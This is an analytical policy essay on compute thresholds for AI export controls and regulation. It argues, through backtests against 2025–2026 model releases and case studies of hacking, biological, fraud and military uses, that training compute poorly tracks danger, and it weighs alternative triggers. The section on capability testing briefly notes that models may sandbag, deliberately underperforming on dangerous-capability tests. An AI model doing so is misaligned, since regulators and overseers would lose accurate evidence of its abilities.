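Tools also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a Claude model to a programmer's files and software, and the combination can do far more programming than the model alone. OpenAI's o3 also scores much higher with tools than without. A training-compute cutoff would treat a model the same with or without tools.

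An agency can classify a model correctly on the day it is exported and still be wrong later, because whoever holds the weights can connect them to better tools as these appear. The developer has a chance to notice and stop such a use if the model is accessed through an API, but not if the weights themselves have been exported.

Barnett argues that the danger from inference is limited when a harmful ability requires a lot of inference compute, because only large clusters can supply it and governments may already be watching those clusters. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which makes it easier to train a large model without a single large cluster.

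### How did 10^26 hold up?

The models released since January 2025 provide a rough test of the 10^26-operation cutoff. If it had marked a real boundary, the models above it should have stayed ahead of those below it for some time.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The following figures are estimates, except for Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models.

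| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10^26 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | 10^26 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 |

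GPT-4.5 may have been the second model above the cutoff, but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. The lowest figure in its row is from a mid-2025 list by Epoch AI, which estimated the model's compute from its test scores. On models whose true compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It is also unsuitable for a backtest because it estimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to get those scores, so it always underestimates the compute used to train an inefficient model.

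Models trained with less compute than the cutoff began competing with Grok-3 almost immediately. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok-3 and indicated that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI infers that its training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o3 followed in April. Epoch AI counts both models among the state of the art for their time and thinks that each used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations. Their state-of-the-art status is hard to reconcile with a boundary at 10^26, although it doesn't show that either model beat Grok-3 on a particular test.

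Transformer reported that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both of which were smaller. It is unclear whether those two models exceeded the cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, and if GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it falls almost exactly at the 10^26 cutoff. An export official would have needed the companies' own records to know whether either model required a licence.

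The clearest evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Those models were presumably better than Grok-3 and Grok 4. If BIS had enforced its control unchanged, it would have covered both Grok models but not most of the Claude models released in 2026.

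One commenter in the thread noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, since the claim covers only "most" models. The commenter guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since then would reduce this to about 10^26. If the guess is right, the cutoff would still catch the most capable Claude models for now but miss many that are nearly as good. The commenter is an outsider, and Anthropic has not confirmed the guess.

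Not all of these failures are due to the passage of time. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, it would take about 17 months to drop from 4.6 × 10^26 operations to 10^26, and if it fell tenfold a year, about eight months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only a week after Grok-3, so the difference in their training compute must mostly reflect the two companies' methods, and a cutoff would have had that problem from its first day. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a better test of drift because both come from OpenAI, which took six months to produce a better model with less training compute.

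### How many models cross the line?

A fixed cutoff also covers more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the European and American cutoffs. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

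| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast number of new models above each fixed cutoff rises every year. If the cutoff instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 new models a year. An agency could plan its staffing around that, but it would struggle to plan for a category that grows 40-fold in less than four years.

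These forecasts are hard to check because there is no reliable count to compare them with. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and couldn't rule out another 22. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's estimates, reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those without one are the newest leading models.

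The available figures suggest slower growth than the forecasters assumed. The highest estimate in the database is now 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra, which is about twice the total for Grok-3 19 months earlier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year and would have reached roughly 5 × 10^27 by then. An unreported model could be larger, but given this comparison and Anthropic's disclosure, fewer models have likely passed 10^26 than the median forecast implied.

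OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the training run for its flagship model shrank. More of the money went into experiments, which don't count toward any training cutoff. The forecasts depended on the earlier relationship between a company's total computing power and the size of its largest training run, which changed within months of their publication.

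### Should a cutoff move down or up?

A cutoff meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. Barnett argues that the same is true of a ban on training above a certain size. If 10^26 was the right cutoff for a dangerous ability in January 2025, then based on the estimates above, the cutoff should now be about 10^25 or 10^24.

A cutoff that falls over time will cover a growing number of old models that pose no threat if it ignores when they were trained. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and would be above a cutoff of 1.2 × 10^25, but it lacks the abilities that 10^26 operations produced in 2025. Training methods in 2023 achieved less with each operation than today's methods do. A falling cutoff should therefore apply to a model according to when its developer trained it.

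A cutoff also becomes useless if it is set too low. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability started at 10^26 operations in January 2025, it would fall to that level around the end of 2028 at a tenfold yearly decline, or in 2033 at a threefold one. These dates are extrapolations, and the true dates are later if efficiency gains are smaller in small training runs. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some efficiency research as well, since they can't lower a limit indefinitely.

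A cutoff meant to preserve a lead should rise as both sides train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Our World in Data estimates annual growth of 4.3 times for notable models of all kinds since 2010. If a cutoff set at 10^26 operations in January 2025 had risen 4.3 times a year, it would now be about 1.6 × 10^27. The largest known training run has grown more slowly since Grok-3, and at that pace the cutoff would be about 2.4 × 10^26.

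Efficiency gains also affect a cutoff meant to preserve a lead over rivals, but mainly for older models. If a rival can now match a 2024 model with a fraction of the original compute, controlling that model's weights brings little advantage, however much compute was used to train it.

After 23 months, the same starting cutoff should have become about 10^25 for one purpose and between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 for the other. BIS wanted its 10^26 control to serve both purposes. The exemption tied to the best open model could have raised the cutoff, but BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower it.

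The European Union faces a related choice about the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so, and that a group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26 with regular reviews. The threshold is meant to identify systemic risk, so efficiency gains alone would be a reason to lower it. Raising it makes sense if experience has shown that models just above 10^25 are mostly harmless, or if regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. Both reasons concern false positives, but a higher threshold would also miss more of the small, efficient models that the backtest found at the frontier.

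## Are the most dangerous uses of AI the ones that need the most compute?

Even if training compute predicted capability perfectly, a cutoff could still miss dangerous models. When BIS chose 10^26 operations in 2025, it called compute a proxy for performance, which is different from the dangers it named: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, military planning, weapons design and mass surveillance. Each of these requires compute both to train a suitable model and to run it on a harmful scale. A training cutoff counts only the training compute, which is very small for several of these dangers.

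### Hacking

Hacking is the danger that fits a compute cutoff best. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix important software before other developers had similar models.

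Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. This fits the argument for a cutoff, in which a developer trains a better general model and a dangerous skill comes with the useful ones. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. An outside guess on a forum page, *My picture of the present in AI*, is about 10^27 operations, based on the hardware that leading companies had in late 2025. If that is even roughly right, the repealed control would have covered the model.

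The size of the jump depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to use that flaw. It combines about 15 hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

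The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to buy 800 billion tokens of Mythos Preview's output. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that earlier AI tools had already scanned.

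Models trained with far less compute are only months behind the leading models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The best open model therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

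The training compute of GLM-5.2 can be estimated from figures for its predecessor, GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, gives 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion in total, and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives 28.5 trillion training tokens.

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

GLM-5's pre-training compute was about a fifteenth of the 10^26 cutoff. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at the same size as GLM-5, so Z.ai would have had to use more than 13 times the original pre-training compute in later training for GLM-5.2 to reach the cutoff. The American control exempted open weights anyway.

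The newest abilities take longer to spread. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model from Moonshot. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 developed no exploits of the most severe kind in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these rates would be lower against a well-run company.

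A high cutoff can therefore identify the models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but only for some months after those abilities first appear. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third to a half as long, which is enough for many crimes. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model.

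### Weapons of mass destruction

A general compute cutoff is the poorest indicator of danger for biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences or from molecular structures. Most are tiny compared with a frontier language model. RoseTTAFold, a popular model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train. A cutoff of 10^26 operations is at least 270,000 times higher. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) reports that RoseTTAFold's developers trained it on eight chips for four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 at the time. The paper concludes that controlling access to computing is unlikely to work for many tools of this kind.

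Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That was still about 270 times the compute used to train RoseTTAFold, and Heim and Koessler knew of only one model estimated to exceed it by July 2024. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, at six times the threshold.

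Lowering the cutoff further would not solve the problem, because compute poorly distinguishes dangerous biological models from useful ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a few have estimates of training compute, which range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Nearly half the models design proteins or small molecules such as drugs. Epoch AI judges that the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that could be misused.

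If data is the main constraint, a rule could be based on training data instead. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed oversight for biological models trained with very large amounts of compute, such as more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data, and for those trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. All the specialised models in Epoch AI's survey used less than about 1% of that example figure, so for now only the sensitive-data criterion could apply to them.

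General-purpose language models pose a different biological risk. The concern in the executive order was that they would lower the barriers for people without expert training. A model's usefulness as an adviser probably grows with its general ability, so this part of the risk may rise with training compute fairly closely. But besides advice and designs, an attacker needs materials and a laboratory, and no measure of a model's training can show who has those. The Stanford researchers found in the 1990s that a country could design a first-generation nuclear bomb on widely available computers.

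### Fraud and influence

Disinformation, which BIS added to its examples in November 2026, takes hardly any compute. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) estimated how much by starting from real cases. The cases included an e-mail fraud that cost a company more than $46 million, a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, voice-cloning scams, and an app that made fake nude images.

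Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured the compute needed to generate each kind on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Puri then simulated thousands of versions of the campaigns, varying the number and length of the messages and the size of the model, up to 30 billion parameters. Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations left out, such as research on victims. Ten V100s would have been enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimates.

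The result concerns the resources these campaigns need and shows little about how much harm AI adds. People carried out both the 2015 e-mail fraud and the referendum campaign before modern language models existed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns, but there is some evidence that they could write persuasively enough. In an experiment Puri cites, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. Training Gemma-7B, a model of that size, took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), or 1/400 of the American cutoff.

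Small models are also improving quickly. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to score 35% on a set of six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Hooker agrees that some harms, including toxic text and leaks of private data, grow with scale, but she notes that they appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

To test whether a government could set a much lower limit, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary tasks and concluded that each takes more than any of the harmful campaigns. The table lists those estimates, converted to operations. The last row applies the usual two operations per parameter per token to Puri's assumptions about the referendum campaign.

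| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's e-mail for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training one recommender system | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Writing 50,000 to 100,000 posts for an influence campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |

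The figures do not support a conclusion that strong. Call transcription and e-mail screening both take less compute than the influence campaign. The e-mail figure also seems to contain an error, because 1,000 employees each receiving 100 messages of 100 tokens makes 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 given in the paper. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10^16, which only just reaches the bottom of the campaign's range.

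Harmful and ordinary tasks overlap in the compute they need, so no limit could block the harmful ones without also blocking many ordinary ones. This conclusion is weaker, but it is enough for Puri's purpose. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs 6 × 10^17 operations in about 25 minutes. These campaigns fall far below the Stanford study's lower bound, which is the computing power an adversary can get whatever the United States does, so export controls on compute cannot help prevent them.

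### Drones, planning and surveillance

Military uses of AI span the whole range of compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) focuses on those that need the least. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small Nvidia computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun was used to train a model that recognises radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The amount of compute used to train a language model is irrelevant to systems like these.

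Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that small recognition models matter more in a war between great powers than frontier language models do. They reason that a cheap drone that destroys an expensive tank or ship costs the other side more than it can sustain, and that a small recognition model can make the drone more likely to hit. The economics are plausible, but the paper does not measure what either kind of model contributes in combat.

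Large models are more obviously useful in military headquarters than on drones, because headquarters staff must read reports, compare options and plan supplies. BIS cited faster military planning and logistics among its reasons for the 2022 chip controls, and Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation includes intelligence analysis and logistics. A model that is generally better at reasoning should also be better at this work, so the link between training compute and military value is stronger here than on a drone. It is unknown how much stronger the link is. Gupta and Reddie give no evidence on this, and BIS cited none in January 2025.

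Mass surveillance shows most clearly how the compute needed to train a model differs from the compute needed to run it. The object detector in Puri's driving example performs about 80 billion operations per image. A government running a similar model once a second on each of a million cameras would need about 200 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, or about 20,000 for 100 million cameras. A system that identified people, rather than only detecting them, would need more. Training the detector takes little compute in either case, but the compute needed to run it grows with the number of people the government watches.

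Puri accepts that limits on compute help with this kind of threat, and with large drone swarms, because more compute directly makes both worse. But the limit has to apply to chips or data centres, because a cutoff on training compute would not cover the model. The cutoff would also not cover the systems that governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already import, which Gupta and Reddie point out are not based on language models.

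### How compute came to define the frontier

Gupta and Reddie mainly argue that policy changed once officials began using compute to describe danger, and they trace that change through research papers, orders and rules. First, scaling research made adding compute look like the most reliable way to improve a model. Then in 2020 the policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that, of the three ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and compute), compute gave the United States its most durable advantage, because a few companies make the chips and a government can control their export. According to Gupta and Reddie, officials turned Buchanan's claim about a bottleneck in the chip supply into a claim about risk.

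Executive Order 14110 is the paper's main example of how "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective". The order's stated justification was AI's potential effects, such as easier access to weapons and more powerful cyberattacks, but it covered models based on their number of training operations. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same number to control model weights. Neither defined "weaponization" of AI in a way that anyone could test.

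They think this made the controls easy to abandon. If a rule is written to prevent specific effects, an official who wants to relax it has to show that those effects have become less likely. The Commerce Department did not have to show this when it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 because of the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. The administration did not have to show it either when it agreed that December to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips.

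This account fits the public record well, since BIS never gave a technical reason for dropping the 10^26 threshold. Even with a better definition, a new administration that disliked ranking friendly countries in tiers would probably have withdrawn the rule. The paper also treats industrial competition as something that gradually entered a security policy, although preserving a lead was one of the policy's purposes from the start. An official could not use a precise definition of weaponisation to work out how many chips China can buy before the American lead is at risk.

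Their proposed definition also has difficulties. It covers any AI system that someone intentionally uses, or could immediately use, to cause harm or "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict". They exclude routine commercial efficiency, but a very good logistics program might or might not qualify, and officials would need to test it to decide. They want governments to test for dangerous abilities first, and then set compute thresholds according to the results.

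### Can other rules deal with small models?

A defender of the 10^26 cutoff can reply that it was never meant to cover drones, fraudsters or protein models, because governments have other laws for those. Fraud is a crime whatever software the criminal uses, and American export rules restrict sales for military and weapons purposes however the product was trained. On this view, the existence of dangerous small models does not count against the cutoff.

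No single threshold has to cover every danger, but other rules must then cover what it misses, and for biological models those rules have large gaps. The 10^23 reporting threshold ended when President Trump revoked the executive order that set it. In Europe, Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* reports that the Commission's guidelines identify a general-purpose model by training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A model that produces protein sequences lacks that ability, even if its training compute is above the cutoff. Voluntary measures do not fill the gap either. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models in its survey but only 1.4% of the other biological models, although many of those are harmless and may not need any.

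The reply also narrows the cutoff's purpose to indicating the risk from the newest general-purpose models, whose abilities nobody has fully catalogued, rather than the risk of AI in general. Mythos Preview shows that these models deserve attention, since its hacking skill came from general training. Hooker similarly describes compute thresholds as a precautionary policy aimed at risks that have not yet appeared, and she wants governments to specify those risks.

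### The argument from national capacity

A country's supply of chips limits how much computation it can do in total, and therefore how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. This can justify controlling chips whether or not any one model is dangerous, and even if small models are as dangerous as Puri says.

The number of copies of a model that a user can run at once can matter a great deal. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated network. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, that is about 8 × 10^18 operations, which would take one H100 about 22 hours at 10% of its peak speed. Counting arithmetic alone, a country with 100,000 H100s could make about 107,000 such attempts a day, while a customer with 758 H100s, just under the data-centre cutoff of November 2026, could make about 800. The model is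 equally capable in both cases, but the country can attack or search far more systems at once. Epoch AI makes the related point that many copies can often share the work of finding flaws by searching in parallel.

Research also depends on total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, whose data include the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, finds that most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work, which training cutoffs don't count. A chip shortage therefore slows the search for better methods as well as the final run. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that all the Chinese labs have far less compute than their American counterparts. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when the article's author joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s. The same article notes that Chinese labs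 can put a larger share of their compute into training, because people in China began using AI later and take up less of the supply.

China's chip supply does not limit how many copies of an open-weight Chinese model run worldwide, because foreign hosting companies can run it on their own chips. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst named Chan says that limited compute makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers for this reason. The chip supply still limits uses that a government would want to keep on its own machines, such as military planning or espionage, and open weights give Chinese researchers no extra chips for experiments.

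The capacity argument is weak where a single success can cause the harm. Puri observes that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute, and that having a thousand times more would not make the result a thousand times worse. The argument is also weak for fraud and influence operations, which need so little compute that no national shortage would prevent them. It is strongest for surveillance, large-scale hacking and research, where output grows with the number of chips.

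The original claim was that a model trained with more than a certain number of operations is likely to be dangerous, which anyone can test by comparing models above and below that number. The new claim is that a country with fewer chips can do less of everything that uses chips. That is almost certainly true, but it is not a claim about whether compute indicates risk. It also gives no reason to draw the line at 758 H100s instead of 500 or 1,000, since every chip adds a little capacity. Defenders of the limit no longer have to show that officials have classified a model correctly, but because hospitals, shops and universities use the same chips, they do have to show that the harm the limit prevents outweighs the useful work it prevents.

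The argument also doesn't obviously support a control on weights. One possible connection is that a country unable to perform 10^26 operations itself gets the result of that computation when it receives a finished model. Training compute would then measure how much computation the export saves the recipient, whether or not the model is dangerous. But that saving shrinks as better methods let the recipient train an equally good model with less compute.

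## Would another trigger work better than a fixed number?

Anyone who rejects a fixed compute cutoff still has to say which models, companies or uses a rule should cover. In an export rule, the replacement should track danger and be hard for companies to game. Officials should be able to apply it before the goods leave and check it when the buyer is abroad.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures on a similar set of tests. These are their ratings for six of them:

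| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | External verifiability | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High | Yes |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Medium | No |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Medium | No |
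| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Medium | Sometimes |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes |

The table's ratings are first-pass judgements made in 2024 by two people who favour compute thresholds, and "medium" for the link between compute and risk looks too high after the releases of 2025 and 2026. But the table shows a real trade-off, since compute gets the top rating for everything except its link with risk, and estimates of risk itself are the hardest to produce.

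### Cutoffs that adjust themselves

Hooker argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as birth weight or the blood alcohol level at which driving becomes unsafe. Training compute changes fast, and a few models use far more of it than the rest. She would therefore replace the fixed number with a formula that selects the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, possibly with separate rankings for general and specialised ones. The European Union similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income so that the line moves with wages.

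This would give auditors a predictable workload and government institutes steady practice. But the number of models selected would depend heavily on what counts as a model. A 5% cutoff would select about 350 of the roughly 7,000 versions in Zhang and colleagues' study, but only 55 of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database. Developers could also game separate rankings. Hooker points out that the Biden order's lower threshold covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could escape it by keeping such data below half of the total.

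A more basic problem for export control is that a percentile ranks models against one another, and a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. The formula would select 5% of models even in a year when none were dangerous, and it would miss most of the dangerous ones in a year when a fifth were. An unnecessary licence requirement can lose an exporter a sale, which is worse than the time wasted on an unnecessary audit. Exporters also can't know in March how a model will rank in December. Officials could use the previous year's ranking, but then the threshold would always be a year out of date.

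Heim and Koessler mention another moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. After Grok-3 came out in February 2025, that threshold would have been about 4.6 × 10^25 operations. It would have covered GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After GPT-6 Astra, it would be 9.4 × 10^25, very close to the cutoff BIS had set.

That result depends on ignoring GPT-4.5. If the highest estimate of its compute is right, the line would have jumped to 4 × 10^26 in the month Grok-3 was released, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4 would have reached it. A line like this depends on a figure that one company keeps secret, and a single wasteful training run would loosen the rule for everybody.

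A yearly multiplier avoids both problems. The government would publish a starting cutoff and a factor by which it rises or falls each year, so exporters could calculate future cutoffs in advance. But officials would have to choose the factor, and they could get it wrong. If they lowered the cutoff threefold a year while the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold, the cutoff would be about 11 times too high after two years. Because the estimates of efficiency differ so widely, officials would have to review the formula almost as often as a fixed number.

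The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so its cutoff could also move as open models improved. But it depended on which models were publicly available rather than on how dangerous they were. A foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, could also have loosened the American control by publishing a good enough model.

A regulator could instead keep a fixed number but apply it to effective compute, the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier date. If methods have become eight times as efficient since January 2025, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 and would exceed a cutoff of 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now. Researchers don't agree on which kind of performance to use or when to measure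 it, and checking the figure could reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Calculating effective compute also requires a performance score, and a regulator who has that score could base the rule on it directly.

### Combining several measures

Hooker also wants governments to stop relying on compute alone. She proposes an index that combines compute with a measure of general performance and tests for the specific dangers a government names. The government could change the mix as its concerns changed. Avoiding the controls would be harder because a developer would have to lower several figures at once rather than manipulate one.

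But an average can hide the ability that matters. Suppose an index averages five test scores out of 100. A model that scores 95 on hacking and 20 on the other four tests gets 35, while a harmless model that scores 40 on every test gets 40. Officials could use each model's highest score instead, but then they would be running five tests, each with its own cutoff.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, criticise compute cutoffs for catching the wrong models, but they still want any replacement to be a clear line. They think a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A numerical index would be clearer, but exporters would still need every score in it before they knew whether they needed a licence.

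### Testing for dangerous abilities

The obvious alternative is to test whether a model can do dangerous things. Developers and governments already do this with standard sets of questions or tasks (benchmarks) and with experts who probe a model for particular weaknesses (red-teaming). Both measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, though neither shows who will use the model or how well the victims can defend themselves.

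A successful test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts at the most severe kind of exploit. If those were independent tries at similar tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who can try many times would probably succeed at least once. Small changes in the wording of a request, better tools or a larger inference budget can also change a model's score a lot.

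Tests are also easier to game than compute. A company can train a model to do badly on a benchmark or, as Heim and Koessler point out, choose favourable tests. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An exporter who needs a low score to avoid a licence has an incentive to accept a poor test.

In 2024 they also doubted that regulators had the expertise to run such tests. That objection is weaker now that CAISI and AISI have tested Kimi K3, which shows that governments can evaluate a foreign model when its developer publishes the weights or sells access. Governments still can't test a closed model that a foreign company keeps for itself, or a model that its developer has not yet trained.

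### Rules about companies and uses

Frontier AI laws could also cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. One advantage is that such a rule doesn't depend on how companies train their models. Caputo (2025) had warned a few months earlier that rules built around pre-training would work less well as developers moved away from it. Under a training-compute cutoff, OpenAI would have appeared to scale back in 2025, because its flagship training run shrank. A cutoff on company spending would have reflected its increased spending on research computing.

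A company's size is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are, because a small company with efficient methods can build a strong model. Spending is also hard to check when the company is private and abroad. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that money spent and number of users correlate even less well with a model's performance than training compute does.

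Export control already relies on rules based on a company's nationality, though not its size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, because a buyer could otherwise avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary in another country.

Rules based on use apply regardless of who developed a system or how much compute it took. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software this way. It treats a program sold to find tumours in scans as a medical device because of its intended purpose, however little compute went into it. Some US states have taken the same approach to AI. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Colorado's law defines a high-risk system as one that makes or substantially influences an important decision on matters such as a person's job, housing, loan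 or medical care. Texas has banned certain uses.

Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should work like this and not depend on compute. The approach suits a regulator who can inspect a hospital or hear complaints from job applicants better than it suits an export agency. A foreign buyer can promise one use and switch to another, as American inspectors of exported computers learned in the 1990s.

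### Compute first, tests second

Many defenders of compute cutoffs favour the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend, in which compute is the initial filter and tests determine the restrictions. Heim and Koessler compare this with American pollution rules, under which regulators carry out a full assessment of the ecological risk only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny and calls for a procedure to update it.

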